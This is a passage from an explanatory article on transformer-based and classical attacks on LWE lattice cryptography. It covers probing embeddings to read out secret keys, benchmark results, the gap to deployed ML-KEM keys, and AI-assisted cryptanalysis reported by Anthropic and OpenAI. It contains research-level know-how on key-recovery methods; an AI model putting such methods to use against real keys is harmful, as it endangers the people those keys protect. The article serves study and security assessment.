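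Researchers can also fit the probe to control labels, made by shuffling the secret's bits. If the probe does as well on these as on the true secret, its success is not evidence of what the table contains. The shuffling should preserve the number of ones in each of the cruel and cool regions, because otherwise a probe could gain an advantage just by distinguishing the regions.

The methods for examining a table also differ in how small a trace of the secret they can detect. Suppose there are 256 positions, 256 dimensions and 30 ones. Each entry still contains random noise from the start of training, with standard deviation τ, which gives each row a length of about 16τ. Training has added the same vector, of length 4τ, to each row that corresponds to a one.

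- Row lengths would hardly reveal the secret. The shift adds about 0.5τ to a row's length, and chance alone makes lengths vary by about 0.7τ.
- Principal component analysis, a standard form of dimensionality reduction, starts to detect a shift of this kind at about 3.1τ. At 4τ, a plot would show the two groups partly separated.
- A probe that uses the difference between the average one and the average zero, fitted on four fifths of the positions, would rank a held-out one above a held-out zero about 98% of the time.

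So if row lengths or a plot show no pattern, the secret may still be in the table.

### A penalty that exposes the secret

Saxena and Lauter also changed the training so that the secret would be easier to see. They applied an L1 penalty to the positional embeddings, which adds the absolute values of all the table's entries to the loss, multiplied by a constant λ:

total loss = prediction loss + λ·(sum of all |pᵢₖ|).

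Here pᵢₖ is the k-th number in row i. A penalty on squares pulls more weakly as an entry shrinks, so entries rarely reach zero. The L1 penalty pulls equally hard at every size, so an entry shrinks to zero unless shrinking it would raise the prediction loss by more than it lowers the penalty. What remains of the table's random starting values should therefore mostly disappear.

According to Saxena and Lauter, this forces the model to isolate the secret explicitly, so that one can read it by inspecting the parameters. A simple calculation suggests why the penalty would favour such a table. Suppose the network needs some entry to differ by δ between ones and zeros, but the common level u doesn't matter. If the zeros have the value u and the ones u + δ, the penalty is proportional to

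(n - h)·|u| + h·|u + δ|.

When fewer than half the bits are ones, this quantity is smallest at u = 0. For n = 256 and h = 30, it is 30|δ| if the difference is placed on the ones and 226|δ| if it is placed on the zeros. The table that minimizes it therefore has rows of zeros except where the secret has a 1. An attacker could sort the rows by size, guess that the h largest mark the ones, and check the guess against the original samples. With a ternary secret, the sizes would reveal the nonzero positions, but the attacker would have to get the signs from the directions of the rows.

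Saxena and Lauter present direct inspection as a replacement for secret recovery methods that require heavy computation. For the 34 cruel coordinates at n = 256 and a 20-bit modulus, Alfarano and colleagues' distinguisher needs about 35,000 predictions after each epoch, followed by 15,000 guesses that each require a regression. Direct inspection instead sorts the rows of a table, which takes almost no time. But secret recovery is a small part of the attack's total computation compared with training and especially lattice reduction, so the penalty is more useful for understanding the network than for speeding up the attack.

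The penalty also changes the network, because it favours solutions that store the secret compactly in the table. Finding the secret there shows only that a network can store it that way. Even when the penalty works, probes and interventions on ordinary networks are still needed to learn where those networks store the secret.

### Why exact accuracy is almost zero

Even a network that computes a·s mod q perfectly matches b exactly only when the error is zero. For a bell-shaped error with standard deviation σ, that happens with probability of about

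1/(σ√(2π)) ≈ 0.4/σ.

This is 13% for the original errors of size 3 and 0.1% for errors of size 400. Lattice reduction makes the errors much larger than that. Alfarano and colleagues measured the spread of these errors in four datasets, and the table's estimates of how often a perfect network would match b are based on those measurements. The estimates assume the errors follow a bell curve wrapped around the modulus, with q = 3,329 for the 12-bit case.

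| n | Bits in q | Error after reduction (uniform = 1) | Exact matches, perfect network | Exact matches, guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 12 | 0.88 | 4.1 in 10,000 | 3.0 in 10,000 |
| 256 | 20 | 0.90 | 1.6 in a million | 1.2 in a million |
| 512 | 28 | 0.70 | 7 in a billion | 4 in a billion |
| 512 | 41 | 0.80 | 7 in 10 trillion | 5 in 10 trillion |

On reduced data, exact accuracy is therefore near zero for every network, so it barely distinguishes a perfect network from one that has learned nothing.

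The angular output lowers exact accuracy further. With q = 842,779, neighbouring integers are 0.0004 degrees apart on the circle, so a network whose angle is off by one degree misses the correct integer by about 2,300. Its exact accuracy would be close to zero even if the samples had no errors.

More forgiving measures help only slightly. If a prediction within a tenth of q counts as correct, a perfect network scores about 26% in the 20-bit setting, and guessing scores 20%. Squared distance on the circle is no better, since the lowest possible average loss is 0.976, compared with 1 for a network that always outputs the centre. Comparing predictions with the exact value of a·s mod q instead of b avoids the problem.

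Low exact accuracy is therefore not evidence that the models bypass prediction, and there are two reasons to doubt that they bypass it in a strong sense.

The first is how the table learns. The starting table is random, and training changes row pᵢ according to

(effect of the output on the loss) × (effect of pᵢ on the output).

If the output did not depend on pᵢ, the second factor would be zero and the row would gain no information about the secret. Weight decay and the L1 penalty also change the table, but they contain no information about s, so any information about the secret in the table comes from the effect of its rows on the predictions.

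The other reason is that the distinguisher recovers secrets from encoder-only models, which works only if the secret affects their predictions.

The readout is better described as bypassing prediction, because once the secret is in the positional table, an attacker can extract it without running the network. How well the later layers combine the coordinates makes no difference to this extraction. It is also possible that the early layers select the right coordinates but the later ones use them poorly. Intervening at each layer and comparing the results with exact sums could show where the prediction goes wrong.

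### Information that a network holds but does not use

A probe can find a quantity inside a network even if the network doesn't use it to produce its answer. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, demonstrated this on an arithmetic task with a known formula. A transformer received a number N below 1,000, a base B from 2 to 30 and a digit position D, and had to give that digit of N written in base B. For N = 255 and B = 16, both digits are 15. The formula is

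digit = ⌊N/Bᴰ⌋ mod B,

where the brackets mean rounding down. It suggests a natural sequence of steps: compute Bᴰ, divide N by it, round down, and take the remainder modulo B.

Darade and Thorat trained three ten-layer networks, which averaged 99.83% accuracy on unseen combinations of N and B. They then fitted linear probes to the networks' internal vectors. At the position where the network reads D, the probes recovered Bᴰ almost perfectly and explained 96% of the variation in the quotient N/Bᴰ. A regression on the raw values of N, B and D explained only 25% and 50% of the variation in these two quantities. The answer appeared late, at the positions that produce the output. These results resembled the sequence of steps in the formula.

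In their first intervention, Darade and Thorat stopped the output positions from reading the D position in selected layers. Blocking the last six of the ten layers left accuracy at 99.75%, but blocking all except the first reduced it to 35%. Most of the useful information therefore moved to the output positions early, although the quotient was easiest to decode slightly later.

They then tested what the output positions were reading from the D position by replacing the keys and values there with those from a second prompt. If that position were supplying the quotient, a second prompt with a different N or B should have changed the answer, but it never did. When the second prompt differed only in D, the network gave the second prompt's answer 99.84% of the time. The output positions were therefore reading only the value of D, even though the vectors there also contained the quotient.

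A search for the connections that mattered most supported this result. Keeping about 20% of the candidate connections preserved 93.4% accuracy, and in that reduced network N, B and D reached the output mostly by separate routes. Darade and Thorat did not work out how the output positions combine N, B and D, and they don't rule out that the formula's arithmetic happens at those positions. They found that the quotient at the D position was not an intermediate step to the answer.

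Some of these quantities were nearly as easy to decode before training as after. For the quotient, training closed at most a third of the gap between the untrained network's score and a perfect one. Random layers mix their inputs in many ways, and a linear probe can often decode a new quantity from their outputs.

An untrained network can contain functions of N, B and D because all three are in the prompt, but nothing in an untrained positional table depends on the LWE secret. A probe that succeeds on held-out positions therefore shows that training put information about the secret in the table. It doesn't show that the later layers use the direction the probe found. One test would be to remove that direction from every row and check whether the predictions get worse than they do after removing a random direction.

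### Storing the secret and computing with it

Suppose the table contains exactly two different rows, one for the secret's zeros and one for its ones. The secret is then fully stored, and the rest of the network receives two unordered groups of numbers. With the same table, the rest of the network could add the numbers in the second group modulo q, add them as ordinary numbers, or return the largest.

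The angular embedding makes ordinary addition particularly easy for small entries. If the first attention layer gives equal weight to the ones and ignores the zeros, it outputs the average of their points on the circle. The sine coordinate of that average is

(1/h)·(sin(2πa₁/q) + … + sin(2πaₕ/q)),

where a₁ to aₕ are now the h relevant entries. For small entries, sin(2πa/q) is close to 2πa/q, so the average is proportional to the ordinary sum. In the 20-bit dataset, a typical cool entry has size 0.066q, and its sine is only 3% below the linear value. A single averaging step can therefore add the cool coordinates without any modular arithmetic.

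The approximation fails for cruel entries. At their typical size of 0.29q, the sine is 0.97, but the linear approximation gives 1.81. Averaging such points gives neither the ordinary sum nor the remainder, so the network needs further nonlinear steps to combine the cruel coordinates. It could combine their angles using products of sines and cosines, as networks trained on two-number addition do. It could also convert the points back to ordinary numbers, add them, and correct for one wrap-around. Both methods could use the same positional table.

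Finding out which one a network uses requires probing the vectors that depend on a, with the untrained network as a control. Researchers would fit the probe to exact values of a·s, so its training labels contain the secret. If the probe has access to every position, it can learn the secret from those labels by itself, so decoding the ordinary sum from such vectors is not evidence that the network does the addition. A probe on the untrained input embeddings would explain about 61% of the variation in the ordinary sum with uniform entries, and more than 99% with cool entries alone.

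The remainder is harder to obtain this way. If the secret has at least two cruel bits and the cruel entries are uniform, the point on the circle that represents a·s is uncorrelated with every individual coordinate, so a linear probe on the input embeddings would not recover it. If a probe could recover that point from the pooled vector just before the output in a trained network but not in an untrained one, the trained layers must have combined several coordinates nonlinearly.

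Researchers would still need an intervention to test whether the network uses this point. They could take two samples with different remainders and replace the part of the first sample's pooled vector that represents the remainder with the same part from the second. If the network uses that part, its prediction should change to the second sample's remainder. Repeating the test with different second samples, whose sums before reduction modulo q differ by multiples of q, would show whether the prediction depends only on the remainder.

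## How the learned attacks compare with lattice attacks and deployed encryption

An attacker who can read the secret from a network has broken the key, whatever rule the network uses. Cryptographers judge a learned attack by the resources it needs and which keys it breaks, and they compare it with attacks that work directly on lattices.

### Three classical attacks

The unique-shortest-vector attack, or uSVP, turns LWE into a search for a single vector. The attacker uses the samples to build a lattice that contains (s, -e, -1), where e lists the errors. With enough samples this vector is much shorter than any other, so a strong enough reduction algorithm finds it and reveals s. For the two samples with q = 17 and s = (1, 0, 1, 0), the vector is (1, 0, 1, 0, -1, 1, -1), whose squared length is 5. Two samples are too few to make it much shorter than the others, since the wrong secret (0, 1,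 0, 0) leaves errors of 0 and -2 and gives a squared length of 6. With hundreds of samples the difference is large, but the lattice also has hundreds of dimensions, and finding its shortest vector takes much larger BKZ blocks than the learned attacks use.

A dual attack looks for combinations of samples in which a almost cancels. The same combination of the b values is then small, whereas for random pairs it would be uniform, so the attacker can solve the decision form of LWE. If the combined value follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the average cosine of its angle on the circle is e^(-2π²σ²/q²), and the attacker needs roughly one over the square of that average in combinations, or about 12 for σ = q/4 and 19,000 for σ = q/2. A hybrid version cancels only some coordinates and guesses the secret at the others.

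The meet-in-the-middle version speeds up the guessing by splitting each guess into two halves. The attacker computes what each half would contribute to b, stores the results in a table, and looks for two entries that add up to the observed values. Guessing six ones among 500 positions directly would mean trying 21 trillion combinations, but there are only 21 million ways to place three ones. The table takes more memory, however. The errors also mean that the entries add up only approximately, so the attacker has to look in several places for each match, and the number of places grows exponentially with the size of the error relative to q.

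### The 2024 benchmark

*Benchmarking Attacks on Learning with Errors* ran the transformer, the cool-and-cruel guessing attack, uSVP and the meet-in-the-middle attack on the same secrets. Its Module-LWE settings use secrets similar to Kyber's, with coordinates from -2 to 2, but only the 12-bit modulus matches Kyber's. Its Ring-LWE settings use ternary secrets, as in homomorphic encryption. At n = 1,024, security guidelines allow a modulus of at most 26 bits for ternary secrets and 29 bits for Gaussian ones, so the setting with a 50-bit modulus is deliberately easy to attack.

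Kyber-like secrets also required a new way to read the secret from the model, because the attacker has to find the values of the nonzero coordinates as well as their positions. The benchmark's "slope distinguisher" adds a number δ to one coordinate of an ordinary training vector and divides the change in the model's prediction by δ. The most common result, rounded to an integer, is the guess for that coordinate of the secret.

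The table shows the highest weight at which each attack solved at least one of ten problems, and the processor time spent on lattice reduction (and on the search, for meet-in-the-middle).

| Coordinates | Bits in q | Transformer: weight | Guessing: weight | Meet-in-the-middle: weight | Transformer: CPU-hours | Guessing: CPU-hours | Meet-in-the-middle: CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
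| 512 | 12 | 9 | 11 | 4 | 90,000 | 4,500 | 25 |
| 512 | 28 | 18 | 25 | 12 | 33,000 | 1,700 | 80 |
| 768 | 35 | 16 | 19 | 14 | 61,000 | 2,100 | 250 |
| 1,024 | 26 | 8 | 12 | 9 | 25,000 | 1,200 | 460 |
| 1,024 | 29 | 10 | 12 | 9 | 37,000 | 1,800 | 570 |
| 1,024 | 50 | 17 | 20 | 16 | 31,000 | 1,500 | 720 |

The transformer and guessing attacks also used one graphics processor for each rotation of the polynomials. In the first setting, the transformer attack took 28 hours of reduction on 3,216 CPUs and then 8 hours of training on 256 graphics processors. The guessing attack took 28 hours of reduction on 161 CPUs and then about six minutes on the graphics processors.

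Comparing weights alone understates how well the meet-in-the-middle attack did. With a 26-bit modulus, it reached a higher weight than the transformer while using less than 2% of the CPU time and no graphics processors. It solves only the decision problem, so it is not treated as directly comparable in the benchmark. But a match in its table also gives a candidate for the guessed part of the secret, which in that setting covers 920 of the 1,024 coordinates. Finding the other 104 would probably take little extra computation.

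The attack is weakest when the modulus q is small. With a 12-bit modulus, the bound on the error is 11% of q, and the search-time formula gives a factor of about 2²², or four million. With 26 bits, the bound is 2% and the factor is 16. Memory also limits the attack. In the 12-bit setting, the table needs 2 gigabytes when the guessed region has six nonzero coordinates, 244 gigabytes when it has eight and 28 terabytes when it has ten.

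uSVP recovered nothing in more than 1,100 hours per setting. This says little about the transformer, because nobody would have expected uSVP to succeed under these conditions. For a secret of weight 4 with the 12-bit modulus, a standard cost estimator calls for BKZ blocks of size 382 and about 10⁶¹ years on one processor. The benchmark's own BKZ could not finish a single pass in three days once the block size exceeded 52. The attack also ran on one CPU, while the transformer had thousands, and it made no use of the fact that most of the secret was zero.

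An accident during the project showed how much the attack's success depends on the data. When the researchers generated the vectors a with the C language's standard random number generator, transformers recovered secrets with 90 nonzero coordinates at n = 256 with a 12-bit modulus, even though the networks themselves had not improved. All five attempts succeeded, each in about three hours, not counting lattice reduction. That generator computes each number from the previous one by a simple linear rule, so the columns of the resulting matrix also follow linear rules, and lattice reduction shrinks such matrices far more than properly random ones.

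### A stronger classical baseline

A fairer comparison uses a version of the uSVP attack that exploits sparsity. Karenin and colleagues tested one called Drop+Solve, in which the attacker guesses a set of coordinates where the secret is zero, drops them, and solves the smaller lattice problem. If the guess is wrong, the attacker drops a different set. For a secret of weight 11 in dimension 512, a random half of the coordinates contains only zeros about once in 2,300 tries. The tries are independent, so they can run on many processors at once.

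In *Cool + Cruel = Dual*, a talk on the same work, Kirshanova reports that a variant of this kind takes about as long as the cool-and-cruel attack and needs fewer LWE samples. The cool-and-cruel attack beat the transformer throughout the benchmark, so the transformer appeared to beat classical methods because the comparison used uSVP to represent them.

Researchers also disagree about whether the cool-and-cruel attack counts as AI. In their paper on the TAPAS datasets, Saxena and colleagues write that AI attacks match or outperform classical ones in some settings, but they count cool-and-cruel as AI because it finds the cool bits by linear regression. Karenin and colleagues classify it as a known dual attack. Their classification fits better because the attack trains no neural network, and it makes the benchmark's best result a classical one.

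TAPAS itself, released in October 2025, gives researchers reduced samples so that they can skip the most expensive step. Saxena and colleagues trained four-layer encoder-only models on it for up to three days each, and ran the guessing attack on the same data. These are the highest weights recovered:

| n | Bits in q | Samples (millions) | Cruel coordinates | Binary: transformer | Binary: guessing | Ternary: transformer | Ternary: guessing |
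|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 20 | 400 | 37 | 33 | 22 | 20 | 22 |
| 512 | 12 | 40 | 411 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| 512 | 28 | 40 | 225 | 9 | 12 | 11 | 13 |
| 512 | 41 | 40 | 69 | 63 | 60 | 45 | 37 |
| 1,024 | 26 | 40 | 750 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

The transformer leads in three of the ten comparisons, all with few cruel coordinates left after reduction. In those three, the guessing attack probably failed because it used plain linear regression to recover the many cool bits, and stepwise regression would improve on that. Finding the cruel bits is less likely to have been the problem, since every test secret had only three or four of them and a computer can quickly check all 66,045 ways to place four ones among 37 coordinates.

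Secrets with so few cruel bits are also unusual at the higher weights. When 69 of the 512 coordinates are cruel, only about 5% of secrets of weight 63 have four or fewer ones in those 69 positions.

### The distance to deployed keys

ML-KEM comes in three sizes, with two, three or four polynomials of 256 coefficients each. All three use the same 12-bit modulus. The secret's coefficients lie between -3 and 3 in the smallest version and between -2 and 2 in the others, and most of them are nonzero.

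| Setting | Coordinates | Bits in q | Nonzero coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM-512 | 512 | 12 | about 352 |
| ML-KEM-768 | 768 | 12 | about 480 |
| ML-KEM-1024 | 1,024 | 12 | about 640 |
| Transformer, 2024 benchmark | 512 | 12 | 9 |
| Homomorphic encryption, ordinary ternary secret | 1,024 | 26 | about 683 |
| Transformer, 2024 benchmark | 1,024 | 26 | 8 |
| Homomorphic encryption, sparse secret | 16,384 | varies | 64 |
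| Transformer, Alfarano and colleagues | 512 | 41 | 75 |

The attacks have reached the dimension and modulus of ML-KEM-512, but only for secrets with a far lower Hamming weight than a real key. After the benchmark's lattice reduction, 388 of the 512 coordinates are still cruel, and a real secret would have about 267 nonzero entries among them. The transformers in the benchmark recovered secrets with at most three nonzero cruel entries, and the 2026 record is eight, with a much larger modulus.

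The same gap appears in how far a·s wraps around the modulus q. With the benchmark's reduction factor of 0.88, the sum for an ML-KEM-512 secret, before it is taken modulo q, has a standard deviation of about 7q, while VERDE's networks needed about q/2. To reach q/2, lattice reduction would have to lower the factor to about 0.06. If we ignore error growth, a plain dual attack could then tell the samples from random pairs with about 19,000 combinations, so the attacker would hardly need a network.

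The number of samples is a smaller obstacle. An ML-KEM-512 public key gives an attacker 512 equations involving its secret, while the benchmark's learned attacks start with more than that.

Homomorphic encryption is closer to what the attacks can break when its secrets are sparse. Some proposed schemes use secrets with 64 nonzero coordinates in dimension 16,384, and transformers have recovered denser secrets than that in dimensions 256 and 512. The main difference is the dimension. No transformer has recovered a secret in a dimension above 1,024, and at 1,024 with a 26-bit modulus, the secrets recovered in the benchmark had at most 8 nonzero coordinates.

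### Objections and replies

Cryptographers can fairly object that the learned attacks depend heavily on lattice reduction. It consumes most of the computation, its quality largely determines which secrets can be recovered, and guessing does better on the same reduced data. *Benchmarking Attacks on Learning with Errors* argues that guessing does not scale well to denser secrets, whereas a better network might. The 2026 results with more training data give this some support, since the networks' rankings reduced the number of guesses. But this has not yet saved more computation than training the networks required.

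A second objection is that NIST's standards do not use sparse secrets. The benchmark addresses this by keeping the dimension and modulus at their real values and increasing the secret's weight, or number of nonzero coordinates, as attacks improve. That is a sensible way to measure progress, but progress has been slow where the modulus is small. At n = 256 with a 12-bit modulus, the highest weight at which transformers have recovered a binary secret rose from 8 in 2023 to 14 in 2026. A Kyber-like secret of that length has a weight of about 160.

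Another objection is that the attacks recover only some secrets, often one in ten at the highest weights. Li and colleagues replied in the VERDE paper that recovering one secret in ten already makes such keys unsafe. They are right about sparse keys, because a user can't tell in advance whether a key is weak, and an attacker who fails can shuffle the coordinates and try again. Their argument does not apply to ML-KEM, whose keys are almost never sparse. The chance that an ML-KEM-512 secret has 11 or fewer nonzero coordinates is less than 1 in 10²³².

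### When a general model devises the attack

A network trained on LWE samples helps recover only the secret key used to generate those samples. A general-purpose model can instead work out a new algorithm, as a mathematician would. The written algorithm applies to every key of a given type, and other people can check it without access to the model.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes an early example, in which researchers used the model Claude Mythos Preview to find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme. They also found a better attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher, but neither attack affected a system in use.

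The quantum algorithm that Anthropic published on 30 November 2026 concerns the deployed standards more directly. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that an internal research version of Claude found it. Anthropic released the algorithm with three other papers that support the security of lattice encryption, and with proofs that the Lean proof checker had verified.

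The algorithm exploits the polynomials that make Ring-LWE and Module-LWE efficient. For k polynomials of degree n, the Cryptography Incident Review Group gives its running time as

n^(poly(k)·log n),

leaving out smaller factors, where poly(k) is some polynomial in k. To see why this alarmed theorists, suppose k is fixed and the exponent is exactly log₂ n. Doubling n from 256 to 512 then raises the cost from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹. An attack that took 2^(n/4) steps would go from 2⁶⁴ to 2¹²⁸.

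The group estimates that breaking ML-KEM-512, the smallest version, would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, rather than 2⁶⁴, even under assumptions that favour the attacker. NIST's lowest security level corresponds to a brute-force search for a 128-bit AES key, which takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts on an ordinary computer. Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026) puts the running time at longer than the life of the galaxy.

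Larger versions of ML-KEM also keep n = 256 and increase k, but the algorithm's speed-up appears as n grows, and it is weakest as k grows. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes an update by Aaronson, who thinks the effect on encryption may depend strongly on whether someone can improve the algorithm's dependence on k. The review group expects improvements soon but does not know whether they will reduce the computation needed to break real systems. It recommends continuing the move to post-quantum encryption, choosing the highest security level an application can support, and combining schemes based on different mathematics.

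Anthropic also found no better classical attack on mainstream lattice systems. Its work did not weaken plain LWE, the main target of the transformer attacks, and the group considers this meaningful evidence for LWE's security. It mentions separate classical attacks on structured lattices that run in slightly less than exponential time and build on a mathematical result from OpenAI.

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their unreleased models had helped find weaknesses in older cryptography that protects the internet. These weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum encryption in the first half of 2027.
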